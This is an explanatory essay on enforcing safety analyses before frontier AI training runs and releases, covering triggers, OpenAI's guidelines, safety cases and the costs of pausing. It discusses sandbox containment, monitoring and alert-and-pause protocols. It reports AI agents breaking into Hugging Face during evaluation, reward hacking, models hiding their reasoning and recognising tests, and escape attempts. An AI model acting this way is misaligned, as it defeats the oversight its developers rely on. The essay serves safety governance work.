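# Enforcing safety analysis before AI training runs and releases

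## What the requirement is and what enforcing it takes

A pre-run requirement obliges an AI developer to complete a specified safety analysis, and have someone accept it, before a training run starts or continues. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or improves a model. Similar rules apply later, before the developer's own staff or customers use the model. All these rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build.

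Two of those companies called for such rules in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (a kind of training explained below). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law built on five principles. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), these include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or puts it to internal use. It is unclear whether such a rule would hold once a company has paid for the chips and promised the product, and its rivals are still developing theirs.

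### Where in a model's life an analysis can fall

Before training a frontier model, the developer decides how much compute (raw calculation) to use, buys or rents the processors, and assigns people. Stopping costs least at this stage because no model exists yet. The developer could do a safety analysis before committing the money, though most 2026 proposals start one step later.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data and picks up its basic abilities. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. The natural time for an analysis is just before pretraining begins. Anthropic made a decision at that point when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. One of its reasons was to protect the model's weights, the learned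 numbers that make up the model, since anyone who steals them has the model.

Next, the developer does reinforcement learning (RL) runs, rewarding the model for succeeding at tasks, often with tools such as a code editor or a web connection. From this stage on, the model takes actions, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment it is not supposed to be able to leave. A developer may do many RL runs on one pretrained model, and may stop and resume them, so OpenAI's wording about "continuing" a run matters. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only this stage. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes the company's caveat that the guidelines do not extend to internal or external deployment.

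Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. A company that builds AI will use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so Amodei wants a fixed waiting period during which a new model may not help build more capable models. He suggests 60 to 90 days for models with a large jump in ability, with the responsible agency free to extend it, as reported in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is voluntarily trying out 14 days. The delay is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build its successor.

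Release to customers is the last stage and the most familiar place for a safety check. The worry shifts as well. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company pairs research with containment, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. (A model is aligned, roughly, if it reliably does what its developers intend, and misaligned if it does not.)

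A rule that applies at only one stage leaves the others unchecked. If the only check comes at release, a developer can train a model, run it in-house for months and use it to improve the next one without breaking the rule. OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, addressed this by requiring safeguards earlier for more severe capability levels. Models with "High" capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, while those with "Critical" capability also need them during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

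### Why the early analysis is the harder one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity in a stated setting. Safety analysis is a looser term for any structured assessment of what a training run or model could do wrong and whether the safeguards suffice. The simplest argument that a model is safe to release is that it could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. Because the model already exists before release, developers can support this argument with tests on which it fails to do dangerous things. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses this "inability argument" to illustrate a safety case. Its main example is deployment, but it adds that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run.

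Before pretraining, though, nobody can run those tests. The analyst has to lean on substitutes, and each has a weak spot.

A developer can forecast what a training run of a given size will produce by extrapolating from earlier models, but it is unclear how far to trust such forecasts. OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why safety cases for AI cannot easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

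A developer can also do a smaller training run first and see how the resulting model behaves. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. This gives better evidence than a trend line, but the behaviour that would justify stopping may appear only at the larger scale.

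The remaining option is to argue that the sandbox will contain whatever model the run produces, whether or not that model is harmless. Engineers can check much of this in advance by attacking the sandbox themselves, but they can only test it against the attackers they have, and the run may produce a stronger one. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this problem by recommending repeated attacks on the sandbox using checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) from frontier runs.

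An analysis before an RL run falls in between, because people can already test the pretrained model but the run will change it. A developer therefore has much better evidence for an analysis required before continuing RL than for one required before starting pretraining.

Safety analysis is needed before a model is finished because harm can occur before release. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The breach set off what ITPro, in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, called a wave of similar admissions. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A check at release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents, and it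 would also come too late to prevent the theft of weights during training.

Even with all of this, a pre-run analysis may still be unreliable. Buhl and colleagues report that critics of safety cases in other industries say the cases create a false sense of assurance. They also report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. A pre-run analysis is especially open to the criticism about false assurance because the model it describes does not exist yet.

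### Five conditions for enforcement

A requirement on paper and an enforced requirement are different things. Enforcement, in the sense used from here on, takes five conditions together:

1. A clear trigger: a measurable condition, such as an amount of compute or a level of capability, that brings the rule into force.
2. An analysis that can fail. Someone has written down beforehand what finding would mean "no".
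3. A reviewer with a veto, meaning the power to stop the run or release whatever the project's leaders want.
4. Detection, so that somebody other than the project team finds out if the team goes ahead anyway.
5. A consequence larger than the gain from proceeding.

An invented company shows how they depend on each other. Larkspur has rented a cluster of processors starting 1 March and expects a rival to launch in May. Its rules forbid any large training run without a safety analysis signed by the head of safety.

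If the rule does not define "large", the project lead can describe the run as a continuation of last year's, and nobody writes an analysis. If the trigger is clear but the analysis is a form with boxes for "risks" and "mitigations", the team can pass by filling in both boxes. With a proper test, Larkspur's head of safety might discover that the sandbox has an open route to the internet, but if she can only advise, the chief executive can still start the run on 1 March. If she has a veto but no view of the cluster, the team can start the run under another project's name. If she finds out in June, the model has been earning money since May, and the company receives only a warning letter.

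The last two conditions combine into one calculation. For a company that looks only at the money, breaking the rule pays whenever the gain from going ahead (*G*) is greater than the chance of discovery (*p*) times the loss on discovery (*L*). If Larkspur's head start is worth $300 million and it has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the loss has to exceed $1.2 billion before obeying the rule becomes cheaper. Better detection lowers that figure, so at a three-in-four chance the loss only has to exceed $400 million. The loss can include a court order to withdraw the model or the departure of staff and customers, as well as fines.

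### Company policy, joint agreement, law

Who supplies these conditions depends on what kind of rule it is.

The most common kind of requirement is a company's own policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also allow for revisions, which is sensible in such a fast-moving field but lets companies change the rules that bind them.

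A company can enforce such a policy internally. OpenAI now runs a system called Control Room, which The Insider described in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The software that runs a model has to get permission from a central service before the model can answer, and any research job in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. The system enforces a rule before a run starts, but OpenAI controls the system. A company can give itself a trigger, a real test and a veto, but it has a harder time meeting the fourth and fifth conditions, because it would have to detect and punish its own violations.

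A joint agreement is a set of promises that companies make to each other or to governments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more have joined since. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, commits OpenAI to independent assessments of its safety controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Under a joint agreement, a developer who holds back does not fall behind the other members. But the agreement does not bind outsiders, and members who break their word may face little more than embarrassment.

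Someone outside the company can enforce a law against the company's will. The strongest legal tool is a stop order, a binding instruction from a regulator or court to halt training, use or release. The frontier-AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed focus mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Company policy and law overlap more than these definitions suggest. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The company chooses much of the content but is then legally required to follow it. OpenAI keeps two documents. When OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what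 the law requires. A promise in one document may therefore be legally binding even if a similar promise in the other is not.

### Who can bind a developer

Amodei argues that only law will secure compliance across the industry. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. His outline would let the authorities block training and internal use as well as release. His argument is strong if any one developer could cause a catastrophe, because the other companies' caution would not prevent it.

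Yet the same essay contains the best-known case for self-binding, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible. It explains why a developer might adopt a visible and fairly cheap safeguard, but much less well why one would abandon a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

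In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It asked for shared standards so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind, but did not name anyone to enforce them.

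OpenAI's record on promises is also mixed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access close to that of an employee. OpenAI signed up four respected organisations in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice but judged that the terms fell short of the pledge. OpenAI had acted voluntarily, and nobody could force it to do the rest.

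Others doubt that there should be such rules at all, at least for now. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy requirements would protect Anthropic and other incumbents, because newcomers cannot afford to meet them. Amodei's outline exempts small start-ups by applying only to companies at or near the frontier, but it would still cover a challenger about to catch up, which is the kind of firm the objection concerns. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited the risk of China closing the gap.

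There is also a technical reason to call the rules premature. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that the methods are at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. If a law requires a proof that nobody can write, regulators will have to block every run or accept bad proofs. Buhl and colleagues recommend a more gradual approach, in which developers start producing safety cases now and governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

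Some critics fear a law that does too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, examined a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and concluded that the bill would arguably make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, rejects managed progress altogether. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, so developers of such systems would have no safety analysis to submit.

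## What triggers the analysis and what it must show

A trigger is only useful if people outside the project can check it and the project team cannot avoid it by redefining its terms. The main candidates are training compute, effective compute since the last evaluation, measured capability, the start of an RL run, and perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text). All are proxies for danger, which nobody can measure directly.

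### Compute

Training compute is the easiest trigger to measure. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, and the largest runs take more than 10^26 of them. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate the total in advance from the number of processors, their speed and the length of the run, and the supplier of the processors can roughly check the figure.

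A threshold determines only when the first analysis is due, so a policy also needs an interval for later tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for tests at least once per doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic's first policy allowed a fourfold increase between tests.

Suppose a developer last tested a model at 10^26 FLOP and now plans a run of 5 × 10^27, fifty times as much, spread evenly over 100 days. If it tests at every fourfold increase in compute, it tests twice during the run, at 4 × 10^26 (day 8) and 1.6 × 10^27 (day 32). The next test would be due at 6.4 × 10^27, after the run ends, so 68% of the training happens after the last intermediate test. If it tests at every doubling instead, it tests five times, on days 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and only the last 36 days of training follow the final intermediate test. If a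 dangerous ability emerges on day 40 and the developer also tests the finished model, the ability goes undetected for 60 days on the first schedule and 24 on the second.

Both schedules have their longest gap at the end, when the model is most capable. A rule could shorten that gap by also setting a maximum number of days between tests. The tests would still miss abilities that only appear later, with reinforcement learning, better prompting or more time to reason.

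The example so far counts raw compute. If the developer's new methods use compute twice as efficiently as its old ones, the run is equivalent to 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the last tested model. The fourfold rule then requires three intermediate tests and the doubling rule six. Adjusting for efficiency probably matters a lot in practice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But the adjustment depends on the developer's own comparison of methods it keeps secret. If the developer reports no gain when the gain was twofold, it skips a test, and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

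### Capability and the start of a run

A capability trigger is closer to what people worry about. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then extended its strictest monitoring rule to all use of Astra involving tools. OpenAI did this on suspicion alone, which is sensible because proof tends to come late.

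One drawback of testing is that the model must already exist. The tests must also draw out everything the model can do, and METR lists evaluations designed for this among the common elements of company policies. The developer's own staff usually write and run the tests. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Even a well-run test gives only a lower bound on the model's capabilities. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, notes that other people will get further with a model than its testers did, so the threshold must be set low enough to allow for that.

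The start of an RL run is a simpler trigger, since no one has to score anything, but the rule still has to define "frontier" and "run". OpenAI's monitoring rule offers one way to define "frontier". It covers RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A named model is a fairly firm reference point, though somebody still has to judge whether the new model matches it. "Run" may be harder to define. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that algorithmic progress can blur the boundaries between training phases. A developer that mixed rewards into pretraining could argue that it never started an RL run.

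### Perplexity

Pachocki's November 2026 essay proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, the developer takes *N* tokens of text that it kept out of training. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then:

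log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that log-perplexity is another name for cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of prediction error in pretraining. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to three correct tokens, its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5 (lower is better for both). A perplexity of 2.5 means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two and a half equally likely tokens.

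OpenAI puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He also writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A developer could therefore use a perplexity limit to decide when to stop and examine a model, but not to decide which abilities to look for.

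One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that the developer can track it throughout pretraining without first eliciting the model's capabilities. It also reflects better algorithms automatically, because a more efficient method reaches a lower perplexity with the same compute. Perplexity has kept improving since GPT-3.5, while ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right.

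Laboratories are hard to compare because they train on different data, test on different data and cut text into tokens differently. According to Mint's *Explained*, comparisons work when models share both a dataset and a tokenization setup. In the only comparison so far, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which thezvi considers directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and the same tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that laboratories may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the prediction error by the length of the text in bytes, so differences in tokenization no longer matter. The laboratories would still need a common test set, and each would have to keep it out of its training data.

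Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from longer reasoning. Pachocki himself says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score might not have applied to GPT-5.2, even though reasoning models arrived in between. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the rest of its compute for RL.

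OpenAI measured its scores on a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders cannot verify these scores, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

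Spacing the limits would be difficult too. No model can predict text perfectly, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow increasingly large gains in intelligence between checks.

Pachocki has not yet set the proposal's first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI wants developers at the first threshold to meet criteria focused on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or automated monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

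A workable rule would probably combine several triggers. Compute would determine when the first analysis is due, the start of each RL run would trigger another, and capability or perplexity thresholds would catch models that have improved faster than expected from their compute.

### What OpenAI's guidelines ask for

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 are the most detailed public account of what a developer might have to write before an RL run. OpenAI wants to make this documentation compulsory. Ideally it would amount to a safety case, but the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to codify its practices. It claims to be close only to requiring the documentation, not to producing arguments as rigorous as a safety case.

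The technical part begins with alignment. Models trained with RL often learn to reward hack, earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training data, and graders (the programs that score a model's work) to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model pressured to produce innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. thezvi lists worst-case stress tests and a review of earlier runs among the other measures.

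For containment, the guidelines say that attacks on the sandbox should also target the infrastructure around it and every service the model could access, such as a stored copy of web pages. Agent transcripts should go into storage that no one can edit afterwards. For monitoring, the guidelines recommend a live system with high recall, which catches nearly all misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. A priority alert goes to a person on call, and if nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically.

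For the operational part, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a "dissent report", in which another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid. The developer also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the developer should be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model. Stopping such a model's own run does not undo the damage if it has already generated training data or graded other models.

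The last part covers serious misalignment incidents. Researchers should look for the cause with ablations (repeating the training with one ingredient removed) or resampling (rerunning the model from the same point to see how often it misbehaves). Staff get regular updates and can ask for the original transcripts. The developer tells affected third parties as soon as possible and, once the investigation is over, publishes the findings and what it will change.

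thezvi calls this a good aspirational list, but doubts that doing all of it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi also wants an attempt to count as an incident even when something blocks it. That seems right. A blocked escape shows that the sandbox worked, but it is also evidence that the model wanted out, and a developer that only counts successful escapes throws this evidence away.

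Only some items in the guidelines set a condition that a run can fail. The automatic pause has a clear one, and the blocking threshold for test awareness would have one if OpenAI published a number. Most of the other items are activities, such as reviewing a dataset or attacking a sandbox, which a team can complete regardless of what it finds.

OpenAI's monitoring rule from August is stricter. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of noticing concerning activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false, and otherwise "are expected to pause the activity". The people who want to continue the activity have to prove that it is safe, although the pause still depends on staff doing what the company expects.

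### A safety case for one run

Larkspur, the invented company with the rented cluster, wants to run six weeks of RL in which its model writes and executes code. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: the scope in which it holds, the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments.

Larkspur's safety case covers one run on one cluster, with a fixed set of tools and no live internet access. It expires if the run exceeds its planned compute by 10% or if anyone adds a tool, so the team can't use an old approval for a new project. Buhl and colleagues include similar limits in their sketch of a safety case, which requires a developer to prepare a new one after, for example, additional training worth more than 10% of the pretraining compute.

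The objective is harder. Buhl and colleagues give the example of defining unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To show from experience alone that its risk is below that threshold, a developer would need about thirty million years of operation without such an event. Larkspur settles for a top claim that it can investigate, which is that the model will not affect any computer system outside the cluster during this run.

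| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: the model cannot reach anything outside the cluster | Two weeks of attacks by Larkspur's strongest models and by checkpoints from a small pilot run; a map of every network route | One successful escape, until Larkspur has closed the route and repeated all the attacks |
| Monitoring: if the model tries, staff will notice and stop it within an hour | 300 staged attempts among ordinary logs; timed drills, some of them at night | One missed attempt, or one drill that takes longer than an hour |
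| Alignment: training does not reward subversion, and the model does not attempt it | Review of training tasks for exploitable flaws; stress tests before the run and at every checkpoint | One attempt to get around a safeguard, even a blocked one; or the model recognising more than 5% of tests as tests |

The containment evidence resembles OpenAI's current tests of its own systems, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or contact agents they shouldn't have access to. The alignment claim borrows from the work of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive for subversion and whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour. The numbers in the table are invented, and Larkspur's reviewer might well want stricter ones.

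If the monitor catches all 300 staged attempts, Larkspur can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of attempts like these. The result would not show how well the monitor catches kinds of attempts that the staff did not think of.

The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If containment fails once in a hundred attempts and monitoring misses one in a hundred, the chance that both fail together is one in ten thousand if the failures are independent, but in the worst case it is still one in a hundred. A model clever enough to find a way out of the sandbox is probably also better at fooling the monitor. The safety case therefore has to include an argument for independence, for instance that the monitor runs on separate machines that the model cannot touch.

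The alignment claim is the weakest, because Larkspur makes it about a model that the training run will change. OpenAI has the same problem, and during training, when it is less certain about alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Larkspur should do the same, and should treat the defeat of any one sub-claim as a reason to stop, even if the other two hold. The top claim also doesn't cover theft of the weights by outsiders, which needs a separate argument.

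### Are these really safety cases?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write from the perspective of safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases for industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the system and update it until the system is retired. In the AI literature, researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and they conclude that it is if testing finds nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development and not simply because test planes stay in the air.

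They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in safety-critical industries, a justification that fails if the techniques that made them useful there do not carry over. Their example of poor technique is a published AI safety case that supports one of its claims directly with evidence, without arguing why the evidence is sufficient. The danger is "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

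Although Buhl and colleagues wrote two years earlier, their paper contains several replies. They allowed for safety cases before a training run, and noted that in some settings developers write the case before the system exists and update it throughout its life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper discusses this briefly. Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case is an argument about outcomes, so a checklist of good practices does not qualify. They say reviewers should assume a system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, and a reviewer who did so would be hard to satisfy with paperwork.

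Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. They also note, citing earlier work by Habli, that the evidence from older industries is thin, which makes those industries' record a weaker foundation than Feakins and colleagues imply.

Feakins and colleagues are right to criticize safety cases that rest only on failed attempts to find a problem, especially if models can tell when they are being tested. It is less clear whether AI developers could base a case on their design decisions instead. Aerospace engineers know which design decisions make an engine safer, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which training decisions make a model safe. OpenAI's attention to flawed training tasks and graders is a step toward that knowledge.

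Their objection to a separate "pretraining safety case" applies directly to pre-run requirements. They argue that it splits up a process whose stages affect each other. But a decision to start a run on 1 March has to be based on a document that exists by then. The obvious compromise is to keep one safety case for the model's whole life and require an accepted version before each stage. Larkspur's reviewer would then see the choices made in pretraining when deciding on the RL run.

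### Why there has to be a failing result

Feakins et al. and Buhl et al. both like safety cases partly because they are flexible, but this flexibility causes a problem for enforcement. Feakins et al. object to turning safety arguments into hard standards, and Buhl et al. warn that very specific commitments may not suit poorly understood future systems. If a law had fixed its containment tests in 2023, developers would now be passing tests that reveal little about models that can break into other companies' systems.

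But suppose Larkspur's rule requires only "a safety case". In February, an attack on the sandbox succeeds. The team adds a paragraph about the escape, describes a planned fix, rates the remaining risk as acceptable and starts on time. This satisfies the rule. The head of safety can object, but she is setting a standard after seeing the result, with the cluster already costing money, and the project lead can fairly say that nobody mentioned it before. A regulator or court would be in an even worse position, because it would have to prove that the company broke a rule when the company had only made a debatable judgement.

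The earlier calculation of when a breach is profitable supports the same point. If a training run or release may go ahead whatever the analysis shows, there is no violation to discover, so the chance of discovery is zero and raising the fine makes no difference.

A rule could require developers to list in every case, before the tests begin, the findings that would stop the run, and require the reviewer to accept that list along with the case. The list could change from one model to the next, but not between the test and the decision. Larkspur could still choose findings that it expects never to see, so the reviewer has to be able to reject the list as too lenient. The reviewer also needs to be free to refuse for reasons not on the list, since an important finding may be one that nobody predicted.

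OpenAI published no such list for its own hold in August. It delayed its largest RL run until it could "establish more evidence of alignment", as quoted by Help Net Security. The company may have had a precise standard internally, but outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had met it when the run went ahead, or whether OpenAI had simply waited long enough.

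## How money, schedules and staff make a run hard to stop

Regardless of how OpenAI decided in August that it had waited long enough, it lost something with every week it waited. Momentum is the growing cost and difficulty of stopping a project as its owner commits money, staff, contracts and public promises to it. Some of the reasons to continue are economically sound, and others are psychological. Better reasoning can correct the psychological mistakes, but the real expenses would remain.

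### Sunk costs and the cost of waiting

A sunk cost is money that a company cannot get back whatever it decides next, so it should not affect the decision. Suppose Larkspur has spent $200 million on pretraining when its head of safety finds an open route out of the sandbox. The $200 million is gone whether or not the RL run starts, so "we've spent too much to stop now" is a bad argument. Larkspur should instead weigh forward costs, which still depend on its choice. For an AI developer, these come mostly from idle hardware, lost sales, a shrinking lead and trouble with contracts.

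Idle hardware is the easiest to price. Say Larkspur's cluster has 100,000 accelerators (the specialised processors that train AI models) and each rents for $2.50 an hour. That price is an assumption, and real rents depend on the chip and the length of the contract. Six weeks is 1,008 hours, so:

100,000 accelerators × 1,008 hours × $2.50 = $252 million

If 60% of the accelerators can serve customers in the meantime, the idle part costs about $101 million.

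Real bills can be much larger. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for compute once all of it arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Six weeks at that rate would cost about $4.3 billion. But Anthropic would lose the full amount only if it had nothing else to run on that compute, which seems unlikely. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company admits it underestimated how much compute it needed.

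If Larkspur cannot cancel its lease, it owes the $252 million in rent whether or not it pauses, so the rent is a sunk cost. It would lose six weeks' use of the cluster by pausing. The rent is only an estimate of what that use is worth, and this distinction can reverse a decision about whether to pause.

Suppose the finished model would earn Larkspur $500 million before rent. The head of safety puts the chance of a serious incident at 10% and its cost to the company at $3 billion, an expected loss of $300 million. Before Larkspur signs the lease, the run is worth $500 million minus $252 million in rent, or $248 million. That is less than the expected loss, so Larkspur should drop the plan. Once it signs, it owes the rent whether or not it goes ahead, so the run is worth the full $500 million. That is more than the expected loss, so going ahead now makes financial sense, even though the risk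 hasn't changed.

If Larkspur could sublet the cluster at full price, it would give up $252 million in rent by starting the run, and the objection would win again. So a commitment weakens the head of safety's case mainly when the hardware has no other good use. (All of this counts only Larkspur's own losses. With the harm to everyone else included, the case for stopping would be stronger at both dates.)

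Lost sales are harder to estimate and may be larger. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). If growth at that pace started six weeks late, Anthropic would take in roughly $14 billion less over the following year. That is close to the most a six-week delay could cost, because much of the growth comes from models already on sale.

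A developer's lead over its rivals has no market price. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, Amodei called his own six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

The safeguards that let a paused run resume also cost money. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, Help Net Security reported. Its expanded monitoring is an ongoing expense, unlike a six-week pause. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored (running a model, as opposed to training it).

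### What Anthropic owes and what it told investors

Anthropic floated on 19 November 2026, becoming the first frontier developer to list its shares. It and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock in the largest flotation on record, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) points out that several of them stand to gain if Anthropic buys more chips and cloud services. Those companies therefore have reason to want the next training run to go ahead, both as shareholders and as suppliers.

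Anthropic has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Earlier counts, which included different things, ranged from about $450 billion to $800 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't cancel several of the largest deals and has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can stop spending whenever they like. Failing to meet some of these obligations could also put Anthropic in default on others, which might force early repayment of debt and cut off its access to compute.

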